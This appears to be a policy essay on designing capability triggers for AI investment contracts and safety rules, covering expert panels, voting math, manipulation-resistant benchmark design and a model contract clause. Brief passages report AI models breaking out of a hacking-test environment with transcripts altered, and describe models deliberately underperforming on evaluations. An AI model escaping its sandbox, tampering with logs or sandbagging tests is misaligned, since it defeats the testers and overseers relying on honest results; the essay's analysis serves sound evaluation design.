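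Parties often appoint one expert each and let those two choose a chair. If each expert then sides with the party that appointed them, the chair decides alone. The parties could instead agree on a list of acceptable experts before signing and let an outside body draw three names when a dispute begins. When OpenAI and Microsoft announced their panel in 2025, they published no rule for appointing its members.

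Payment creates a similar problem, because an expert who hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever provides it. ISDA's *Market Consultation on Issues and Solutions from the Independent Review* (2024) asked whether a fee on each swap should fund the determinations committees. For a single contract, both parties could deposit the panel's fees before the test, so neither could threaten to withhold them.

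AGMAI's members avoid the problem by working unpaid. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they have signed nothing that restricts what they can say, apart from confidentiality requirements, and that the Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical support. He also admits that the impetus for the group came from OpenAI, although the company didn't contact every member. This disclosure is useful because critics could use it against the group.

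Conflicts of interest can be less direct than a fee. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't prove that the panel's assessments were biased, but a disclosure form limited to shares would miss them. Panelists should also disclose grants, consulting work, job offers and bets on prediction markets, and update the list until they decide whether the threshold has been reached.

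### Secrecy, reasons and votes

Anonymity protects panelists from bribes and threats, but it also hides their interests, as WHO found after the 2009 flu pandemic. A panel could keep its members' names from the public until it decides, then publish them with their interests and reasons. Until then, an outside body would have to check for conflicts of interest.

Written reasons make it easier to see whether a panel applied the agreed definition. They also give the losing side material for a lawsuit, which may be one reason Clay gives none. When a finding affects the public, written reasons are probably worth the extra lawsuits.

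The voting rule determines which kind of error is more likely. Suppose each of five experts has an 80% chance of judging a model correctly, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed to declare | Chance of missing a capable model | Chance of declaring an incapable one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |

Real experts would do worse because they would read the same test report and might all miss the same flaw. Even so, a four-vote rule clearly favors the investor in the engineer contract. For a safety duty, the contract or law could instead require four votes to find that the model is below the threshold. Only 0.7% of capable models would then be exempt from the safeguards, but the developer would have to apply them to about a quarter of harmless models.

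Panels can also fail to reach a decision. WHO's committee on COVID-19 tied in January 2020. An ISDA committee once dismissed the question of whether the commodities trader Noble Group had defaulted, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA DC decides on Noble Group, prompts questions on reform*. An odd number of members prevents ties unless one resigns or abstains.

If the investor owes nothing until the panel rules, it gains by slowing the panel down. At 8% annual interest, each day's delay of a $1 billion payment is worth about $219,000. A deadline, with a named replacement panel if the first one misses it, limits the delay. Charging interest from the date of the test removes most of the gain. Under a safety policy, safeguards should stay in place until the panel rules, since otherwise a developer could escape them by withholding information the panel needs.

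### Judgment or formula

The proof checker Lean applies about as strict a formula as anyone could write, but people still have to judge what it has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases no one had yet done them systematically. A benchmark corresponds much less closely to an engineer's work than a formal theorem does to an informal one, so the case for human judgment is stronger for benchmarks.

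OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, another Clay problem, supports both sides of the argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI maintains that its proof establishes one of the official statements that count as a solution. Scientific American agrees that the problem is solved "as written". But the method depends on an element missing from the problem as many experts imagine it, and some mathematicians may call this a loophole. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but Clay may still have to decide, because under its rules no one can apply.

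Someone who favors judgment would want Clay to consider the purpose of its problem, but Clay chose the wording. A developer that spends years meeting written terms can fairly complain if a panel later applies the terms that experts had in mind instead. Judgment also makes a contract harder to price, because an investor has to predict the panel's decision as well as the technology. The suit dispute shows how badly judgment can go when the people deciding may have money on the answer.

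Expert judgment is least harmful before signing, when experts can challenge the definition and the test without knowing whom their changes will help. After signing, the panel needs only enough discretion to handle problems the experts missed. For instance, it might reject a passing score if four of five members agree that the model had already seen the questions. If the panel had a general power to ask whether the model is "really" as good as an engineer, it would reopen the argument that the threshold was meant to settle.

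## How should a capability trigger be built?

Madhav and colleagues argue that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and pre-agreed. They were writing about epidemics, where publishing a trigger's terms doesn't change how a virus spreads. But an AI developer can read the terms and train its model to meet them, so each of the five qualities can also help someone who wants to manipulate the declaration.

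| Quality | Why both sides want it | How it can help a manipulator | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Both can predict when it will pay | A single number is a single target | A few tests and one short formula |
| Transparent | Everyone can see the data and repeat the calculation | A developer can train on published questions | Publish the procedure now and the questions after use |
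| Objective | Different people get the same measurement | The easiest things to measure may be far from the capability | Human graders who follow written rules |
| Verifiable | Outsiders can confirm the result | Checking a test means showing it to more people, who may leak it | Several testers who keep full records |
| Pre-agreed | Nobody has to argue about the terms in a crisis | The parties have years to prepare for a known test | Agree in advance on how to replace a test |

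The conflict is sharpest for transparency. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that publishing a test's questions makes the test less valid, because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedure, including who writes the questions and how they check for leaks, makes it more valid, because outsiders can hold the test's owner to account. These conclusions follow from the assumptions of the paper's model, so they are more an argument than a finding, but the distinction is useful for a contract.

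*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical policy, has a public method, 30 public questions and 112 sealed ones. It also shows why the parties should fix the threshold before anyone sees a result. Its developers set the threshold at 90% in July 2026, before running any model, then raised it to 95% in September, after they had results. Nothing suggests bad faith, and no payment depended on the change. But in the engineer contract, a party that could make the same change could use it to avoid paying $1 billion.

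### When manipulation pays

Manipulation pays when the expected gain exceeds the cost. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) describes a trader who used $10 million to distort the price feed of Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform. This inflated the value of the trader's collateral, allowing the trader to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million before defaulting.

In the engineer contract, suppose the full $1 billion falls due at a score of 90%, and the developer can add a point to its score for $20 million without making the model any more useful. Closing a gap of d points is worthwhile if

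$20 million × d < $1 billion, or d < 50.

A developer whose model's true score is 41% would therefore still profit from faking a score of 90%. If there were a 50% chance that someone would discover the faking and cancel the payment, the limit would fall to 25 points, which is still a lot.

If the contract instead spreads the $1 billion evenly over 100 points, each point is worth $10 million. Faking a point costs $20 million, so the developer loses $10 million on each point it fakes.

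*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) provides the theory behind this kind of graded payment. In its model, people differ both in the quality a decision-maker wants to measure and in their ability to game the measure. The more strongly the decision depends on the data, the more the data reflect gaming ability instead of quality. The decision-maker does best by promising in advance to respond less strongly than the data seem to justify.

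In one of their illustrations, a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to the latest data ends up responding to it with a strength of 0.7, but would do better by committing in advance to 0.6. At 0.6, people game the measure less, so the data become more reliable and a response of 0.75 would then look justified. The decision-maker has to stay at 0.6 anyway, because raising the response would bring the gaming back. This is a good reason to set the payment scale in the contract rather than leave it to a panel.

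A flatter payment also weakens the reward for real progress. If a real improvement costs the developer $15 million a point, a payment of $10 million a point wouldn't justify the work on its own. The contract needs to pay more per point than a real improvement costs and less than a faked one costs, or between $15 million and $20 million in this example. It should therefore spread the $1 billion over 50 to 67 points.

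No payment scale can do both jobs if faking is cheaper than improving, and it often is. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 35 points. Most of the other devices below make faking more expensive.

### What financial benchmarks add

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, study an administrator who estimates the price of an asset from reported trades. Some of the traders also hold contracts that depend on the estimate, so they may trade at a false price to move it. In their model, a trader manipulates if there is some trade size s for which

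R × f(s) > γ × s.

R is the trader's profit when the benchmark moves by one unit, f(s) is the weight the administrator gives to a trade of size s, and γ is the cost per unit traded of distorting the price by one unit.

The administrator can't change R but can choose the weights. Small trades should get almost no weight because they are cheap to fake. Above a certain size, all trades should get nearly the same weight, because otherwise the traders with the most at stake would make enormous trades. Since the weights have to add up to one on average, the administrator can't reduce all of them. With n traders, the administrator can deter everyone only if the largest R is no more than n × γ × the average size of an honest trade.

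Allowing some manipulation can be better than deterring all of it, even when full deterrence is possible. In one example with ten traders, the weights that prevent all manipulation give an average squared error of about 0.167. Other weights, under which each trader has a one in five chance of manipulating, reduce the error to about 0.16 because they make better use of the honest trades. Allowing manipulation is less attractive in a contract between two parties, where a few bad data points may come from the one developer being paid, without many honest traders to offset them.

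The same reasoning can set the weights in a score that combines several AI tests. Suppose each point of the combined score is worth $10 million, and faking a point costs $5 million on sealed work tasks, $1 million on a public coding benchmark and $6 million on audited sales. A test's weight should be no more than the cost of faking a point on it divided by $10 million, so the limits are 50%, 10% and 60%. These add up to 120%, so the parties could choose weights below every limit, such as 45%, 5% and 50%. If the costs were $3 million, $1 million and $4 million, the limits would add up to only 80%, and no set of weights would prevent manipulation. The parties would then have to reduce the total payment to $800 million or find tests that are harder to fake.

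Duffie and Dworczak's model has limits that matter more for AI than for finance. It assumes that traders don't collude, although *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) adds a formula that resists one form of collusion. The administrator can't impose fines, and the formula has to be linear in prices, which excludes medians. The model also assumes that traders are as likely to want the benchmark higher as lower. In the engineer contract, one developer influences every test and always wants a higher score, so the distortions don't cancel out.

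Hernando-Veciana does allow for medians, and finds that the best formula depends on how the cost of manipulation behaves. The mean is best if each additional unit of distortion costs more than the last. The median is best if a manipulator pays a fixed cost for each source and can then distort it freely. In between, a mean that leaves out the extremes is best. AI tests are probably closer to the fixed-cost case, because a developer that obtains the answers to a test can raise its score as much as it likes. This favors using the median result of several tests.

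### Three tests instead of one

Suppose three independent tests each detect 80% of capable models and wrongly pass 5% of incapable ones. If two of the three have to agree, the chance of detecting a capable model is

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896,

and the chance of passing an incapable one is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007.

Both error rates are lower than with a single test. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly half of the capable models. The table also shows what happens if an interested party captures one tester, who then gives the same answer whatever the model can do. Each cell gives the share of capable models detected, then the share of incapable models passed.

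| Passes needed | All testers honest | One always passes the model | One always fails the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2%, 14.3% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 9.8% |
| Two of three | 89.6%, 0.7% | 96%, 9.8% | 64%, 0.3% |
| Three of three | 51.2%, 0.01% | 64%, 0.3% | 0%, 0% |

Under the two-of-three rule, a developer that captures one tester raises the false alarm rate to 9.8%, about thirteen times the rate with no capture. An investor that captures one reduces detection from 89.6% to 64%. Both effects are serious, but if there were only one tester, capturing it would decide the outcome. Under each of the other two rules, one of the parties could decide the outcome by capturing a single tester.

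The benefit shrinks if the tests make the same mistakes. If all three always gave the same answer, they would be no better than one test. If a shared flaw made them agree in half of all cases and they were independent in the rest, the two-of-three rule would detect 84.8% of capable models and wrongly flag 2.9% of incapable ones. That false alarm rate is four times the rate for independent tests.

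It isn't easy to check whether two tests give wrong results for the same models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models from ten developers and tries to predict each developer's scores on a science test from its coding scores. The parties could do the same with their proposed tests, but similar scores wouldn't reveal shared errors, because two good tests of one capability should also give similar scores. The parties therefore need some independent evidence of what the models can do. Using different firms' tasks, different graders and different software for each test makes shared errors less likely, but doesn't show how common they are.

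Requiring a system to pass tests in several skills also creates a loophole. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can sometimes meet a list of requirements by mixing models that each fail it. Suppose a system must average at least 70% in coding and at least 70% in planning. One model scores 95% in coding and 55% in planning, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a service that picks between them at random, with equal probability, averages 75% in each skill. The contract can prevent this by requiring one saved version of one model to take every test, but that also excludes legitimate products that send each task to the model best suited to it.

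Adding conditions also adds ways for a trigger to fail, as Meenan points out about the pandemic bonds. Three tests under one short rule are manageable, but seven conditions that must all hold at once are too many.

### Sealed tests and fixed conditions

Keeping the questions secret is the most obvious way to make faking harder, but evidence on how much it helps is mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers built closely matched, unpublished versions of a public question-answering test. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version. By contrast, the public and private halves of *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97. Models even did slightly worse on AusClinBench's public questions than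 on its sealed ones. None of these tests had $1 billion at stake, though, so they may understate what a motivated developer would do.

Sealing the questions also leaves other routes open. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways for a model to reach an answer without the skill being tested, and a private test closes only one of them:

- The model has seen the question itself in training. Sealing prevents this.
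- It has seen the document that the question came from, such as a published medical case.
- It is supposed to predict something that had already happened when its training ended.
- It has practiced on so many similar questions that it can follow the pattern.
- It finds the answer during the test, for instance in leftover files or online.

Because of the last route, someone has to certify each run as well as the test. This usually means cutting off access to the answers and reading the logs afterward. Even that can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

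Angulo and colleagues also had two people review 41 documents that report AI test results. Only 13% stated how much effort had gone into elicitation. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, so the figure is rough, but it is low enough to show that the parties to a contract can't rely on normal practice. They have to specify the harness, tools, number of attempts and spending limit in the contract. But fixed conditions go out of date, and a better harness may appear a month after the parties sign.

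Sealed tests can also reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers, their customers and the organizations that test them. Private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to investigate because they chose the simulation's assumptions. It is still a reason for a contract to let both sides criticize the kinds of task in advance, even though neither sees the actual tasks.

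If some gaming is unavoidable, the parties can raise the threshold to allow for it. According to *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), Perez-Richet and Skreta showed in 2022 that the best pass mark can be higher than the standard the tester cares about. If everyone expects a developer to add five points by gaming the test, an investor who wants 90% should ask for 95%. This is unfair to an honest developer, which then has to game the test as well to get paid.

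### Canceling a manipulated result

A clause that cancels manipulated results discourages manipulation only if someone can prove the manipulation happened. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that, for most closed models, nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. The paper's method compares a model's answers to the original questions with its answers to reworded ones. This comparison can reveal that a model has memorized the wording, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model never saw the material.

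A contract can avoid this problem by canceling a result without blaming anyone. The testers would give the model a public set of tasks and a sealed set of matching difficulty. If the public score was more than, say, eight points above the sealed score, the model's skill may not carry over to new tasks, so the sealed result would count only after a second laboratory repeated it with fresh tasks. Fines would require evidence that someone acted deliberately, such as emails or stolen questions. The drawback is that an honest developer may have to wait for a retest because its model's training data happened to include the public tasks.

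### Dates, defaults and other devices

Several simpler devices deal with failures that earlier triggers have already suffered.

| Device | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Either side can call for a determination | OpenAI alone could start the review of its AGI declaration | Nuisance calls, unless the caller pays and the number is limited |
| A default for unclear evidence | Anthropic spent months unable to rule a capability in or out | Whoever the default disfavors bears the cost of errors |
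| A backstop date | A disputed definition could have kept OpenAI and Microsoft arguing for years | A rush to influence the result just before the date |
| A small discretionary fund | Ebola in Congo didn't meet the pandemic bonds' conditions | Lobbying, and uncertainty about who will get the money |
| Replacement of expired tests | ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in six months | A new argument over each new test |
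| A trial run on past models | The pandemic bonds' growth test surprised even specialists | Time, and the risk of leaking the tasks |

The discretionary fund corresponds to the World Bank's cash window. Madhav and colleagues recommend written rules for who decides and what the money is for, because beneficiaries will otherwise see the decisions as arbitrary. In the engineer contract, the parties could set aside $50 million for a panel to award if a system is plainly doing engineers' work but a fault in the tests keeps its score down. The sum should be small, because an interested party can lobby the panel more easily than it can move a score.

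Replacing a test gets harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart. They also expect companies to put more effort into influencing a test as more money depends on it, mostly by arguing over what it should include. Before signing, the parties should therefore agree on who will write replacement tests, and they should pay for those tests in advance.

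Madhav and colleagues recommend a trial run that applies a draft trigger to past events to see which would have set it off. The parties to the engineer contract would choose ten models from the last two years and separately write down which ones should have earned a payment. If their answers differ, they don't mean the same thing by "the work of a skilled engineer", and it is much better to find this out before signing. They would then run the tests and adjust the terms if the results don't match their answers.

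Madhav and colleagues also warn against designing a trigger around the most recent event, and testing it on ten recent models would encourage that mistake. Adding hypothetical cases helps, such as a system that writes excellent code but costs more than an engineer. However, a trial on old models can't show how well the trigger resists manipulation, because their developers had no reason to beat it.

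### The engineer contract, rewritten

In plain words, a better version of the contract might read as follows.

1. The investor will pay the developer up to $1 billion, depending on how well one saved version of the developer's AI model does the work tasks of a software engineer with five years' experience.
2. Each side may call for up to two determinations a year by sending a signed notice that names the version and cites this clause. The side that calls pays the cost.
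3. Three laboratories, in which neither side has an interest, each give the model 200 unpublished tasks from different firms. The model gets one attempt at each, with the tools that the developer sells to customers, and may not cost more than an engineer would.
4. The laboratories block access to the solutions and keep full logs. A task counts as done if the firm's engineers, without knowing who did it, accept the work unchanged and find no serious fault within 30 days.
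5. Human engineers do 50 of each laboratory's tasks under the same rules. If the firms accept less than 90% of their work, the laboratory must replace its tasks.
6. The middle of the three scores is the result of the round. The laboratories run a second round with new tasks three months later, and the lower of the two results counts.
7. The investor pays nothing at 30% or below and $1 billion at 90% or above. The payment rises evenly in between. A later determination can increase the total but not reduce it.
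8. The investor pays within 30 days of the final report, with interest from the date of the notice.
9. If either side obtains the tasks early or influences a laboratory, the round doesn't count. That side pays for a new round and owes the other $100 million.
10. The investor may not cut back any computing power it has agreed to supply. Ending another agreement between the parties doesn't end this one.
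11. This clause expires on December 31, 2028, but any determination called by then still counts.
12. A three-member panel settles disputes and may replace a faulty test. It may not change the payment scale.

The payment rises by $16.7 million a point, which is more than the assumed cost of a real improvement but less than the assumed cost of a faked one. Using the middle score has the same effect as the two-of-three rule, because it can reach a given level only if at least two laboratories' scores do. The human engineers' 90% pass mark protects the developer against impossible tasks by ensuring that full payment never requires more than people can manage.

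### Attacking the new clause

If the developer bribed one laboratory to always report 100%, the middle score would become the higher of the two honest ones. For a model with a true score of 60%, that would add less than two points on average, worth under $33 million. With a single laboratory and a single threshold, the same bribe could bring in the full $1 billion.

A developer could also keep requesting determinations until it got a lucky score. With 200 tasks per laboratory, chance typically moves the middle score up or down by about 2.3 points. If each determination used a single round, keeping the best of four would add about 2.4 points, or $40 million. Because each determination uses the lower of two rounds, keeping the best of four would add only about 0.6 points, or $10 million. But the same rule lowers the score of a developer that asks only once by about 1.3 points on average, or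 $22 million.

The developer's best attack is to find a cheaper way to fake a higher score. The clause is based on an assumed cost of $20 million for each point faked, but nobody knows the real figure. If the developer could train a model to please reviewers for $5 million a point, raising its score from 60% to 90% would cost $150 million and bring in $500 million. The main remaining protection would be the variety of the tasks, because a model probably has to do good work to satisfy hundreds of engineers at different firms. It could still learn to write neat code with faults that take more than 30 days to appear.

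Capturing a laboratory is worth about as much to the investor as to the developer. The investor gains little by delaying payment, because interest runs from the date of the notice. The limit on determinations also has to apply to each side separately. If they shared it, the investor could use up both determinations on a weak model in January and block the developer from getting one for the rest of the year.

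Most of the remaining danger from the investor lies outside the tests. An investor that supplies the developer's computing power could slow the next training run by delivering late and blaming a chip shortage. The tenth term forbids this, but the developer would have to prove the breach in court, as Auris's shareholders did against Johnson & Johnson. Buying from a second supplier would protect the developer better.

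Even without manipulation, the investor could pay $1 billion for a model that completes 90% of separate tasks but can't do the rest of an engineer's job. A trigger that both sides can check comes with this basis risk, and the investor should account for it when agreeing on the amount.

### When a declaration brings a burden

Under a safety policy or law, the developer usually wants a low score, which is much cheaper to produce than a high one, and weak elicitation may even save money. A gradual scale therefore can't make manipulation unprofitable by itself, but adding safeguards in steps as scores rise reduces what the developer saves by staying just below any one threshold.

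Fines have to be large enough that developers don't profit from hiding a capability. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million a year, and a developer that hides a capability has a 25% chance of being caught. It expects to save 0.75 × $200 million, or $150 million. If it is caught, it has to apply the safeguards anyway and pay a fine, so the fine has to exceed $600 million to make hiding unprofitable. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would reduce that to $200 million. A regulator that can't impose very large fines therefore has a strong reason to use outside testers with full access to the model, since they make detection more likely.

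The rule for combining tests should also change, so that any one of three tests can require safeguards. Safeguards would then cover 99.2% of capable models, or 96% if the developer has captured one tester, but they would also cover 14.3% of harmless models. Testers should use the strongest realistic harness instead of a fixed one. A finding that a model is below the threshold should expire after perhaps six months. If the developer hasn't obtained a new one by then, the safeguards apply, so the developer can't gain by delaying the next test.

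The model itself may also deliberately underperform on tests. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of this, including correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer and much worse results on tests than in real use. Testers can look for these signs only if they can see the model's reasoning and some record of how customers use it.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) offers a way to decide what testers should look for first. It studies an employer who keeps a worker on probation and can search for proof that the worker is good or proof that the worker is bad. Searching for proof that workers are good clears good workers sooner but leaves bad ones waiting, while searching for proof that they are bad identifies bad workers sooner but leaves good ones waiting. Testing too intensively defeats the purpose because it gives bad workers a reason to imitate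 good ones.

Applied to AI, this suggests that if safeguards stay in place during testing, testers should look for evidence that the model is harmless, because a dangerous model then remains under safeguards while they look. If the developer can release the model in the meantime, testers should look for evidence that it is dangerous. But Cetemen and Dilmé's main theoretical model assumes conclusive tests, and no test can prove that an AI model lacks an ability, so a search for evidence of harmlessness can at best produce a strong argument.

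Their employer also benefits from committing to a fixed testing policy, because it will later be tempted to stop early or test less. A regulator faces the same temptation after a developer passes several tests in a row. Putting the testing schedule into law protects against this, though some tests will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Duties that shouldn't depend on capability

Some critics would avoid most of these problems by not using capability as a condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators more often use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending, and computing power at least is concrete and precise. It also warns that a general capability threshold would miss some specialized systems that could be dangerous even though they do badly on general tests.

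The objection is right about many duties. Reporting serious incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and securing models against theft make sense whether or not a model has reached a particular capability level. If a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and reliably determining whether a model has reached that level costs $5 million, it is cheaper to apply the safeguard to every large developer. Lawmakers can use revenue or computing power to exempt small companies.

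The objection is weaker for duties that are expensive and needed only because of a specific ability. Security strong enough to keep out a foreign government might be essential for a model that can design a biological weapon but a waste of money for one that can't. A size threshold would impose that security on large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A capability trigger is justified when both errors are serious. Even then, size can determine which developers have to be tested, and the thresholds need to be easy to change, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

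Private contracts can often do without a declaration too. If the investor in the engineer contract mainly wants engineering work, it could pay $1,000 for each task that its own staff accept, up to a million tasks. The developer could earn the same $1 billion, and nobody would have to decide whether the system is as good as an engineer. The investor could still reject good work to avoid paying, but each dispute would involve only $1,000. However, the developer would get the money only as it delivers work, so this arrangement doesn't help a developer that needs the $1 billion to train the model.
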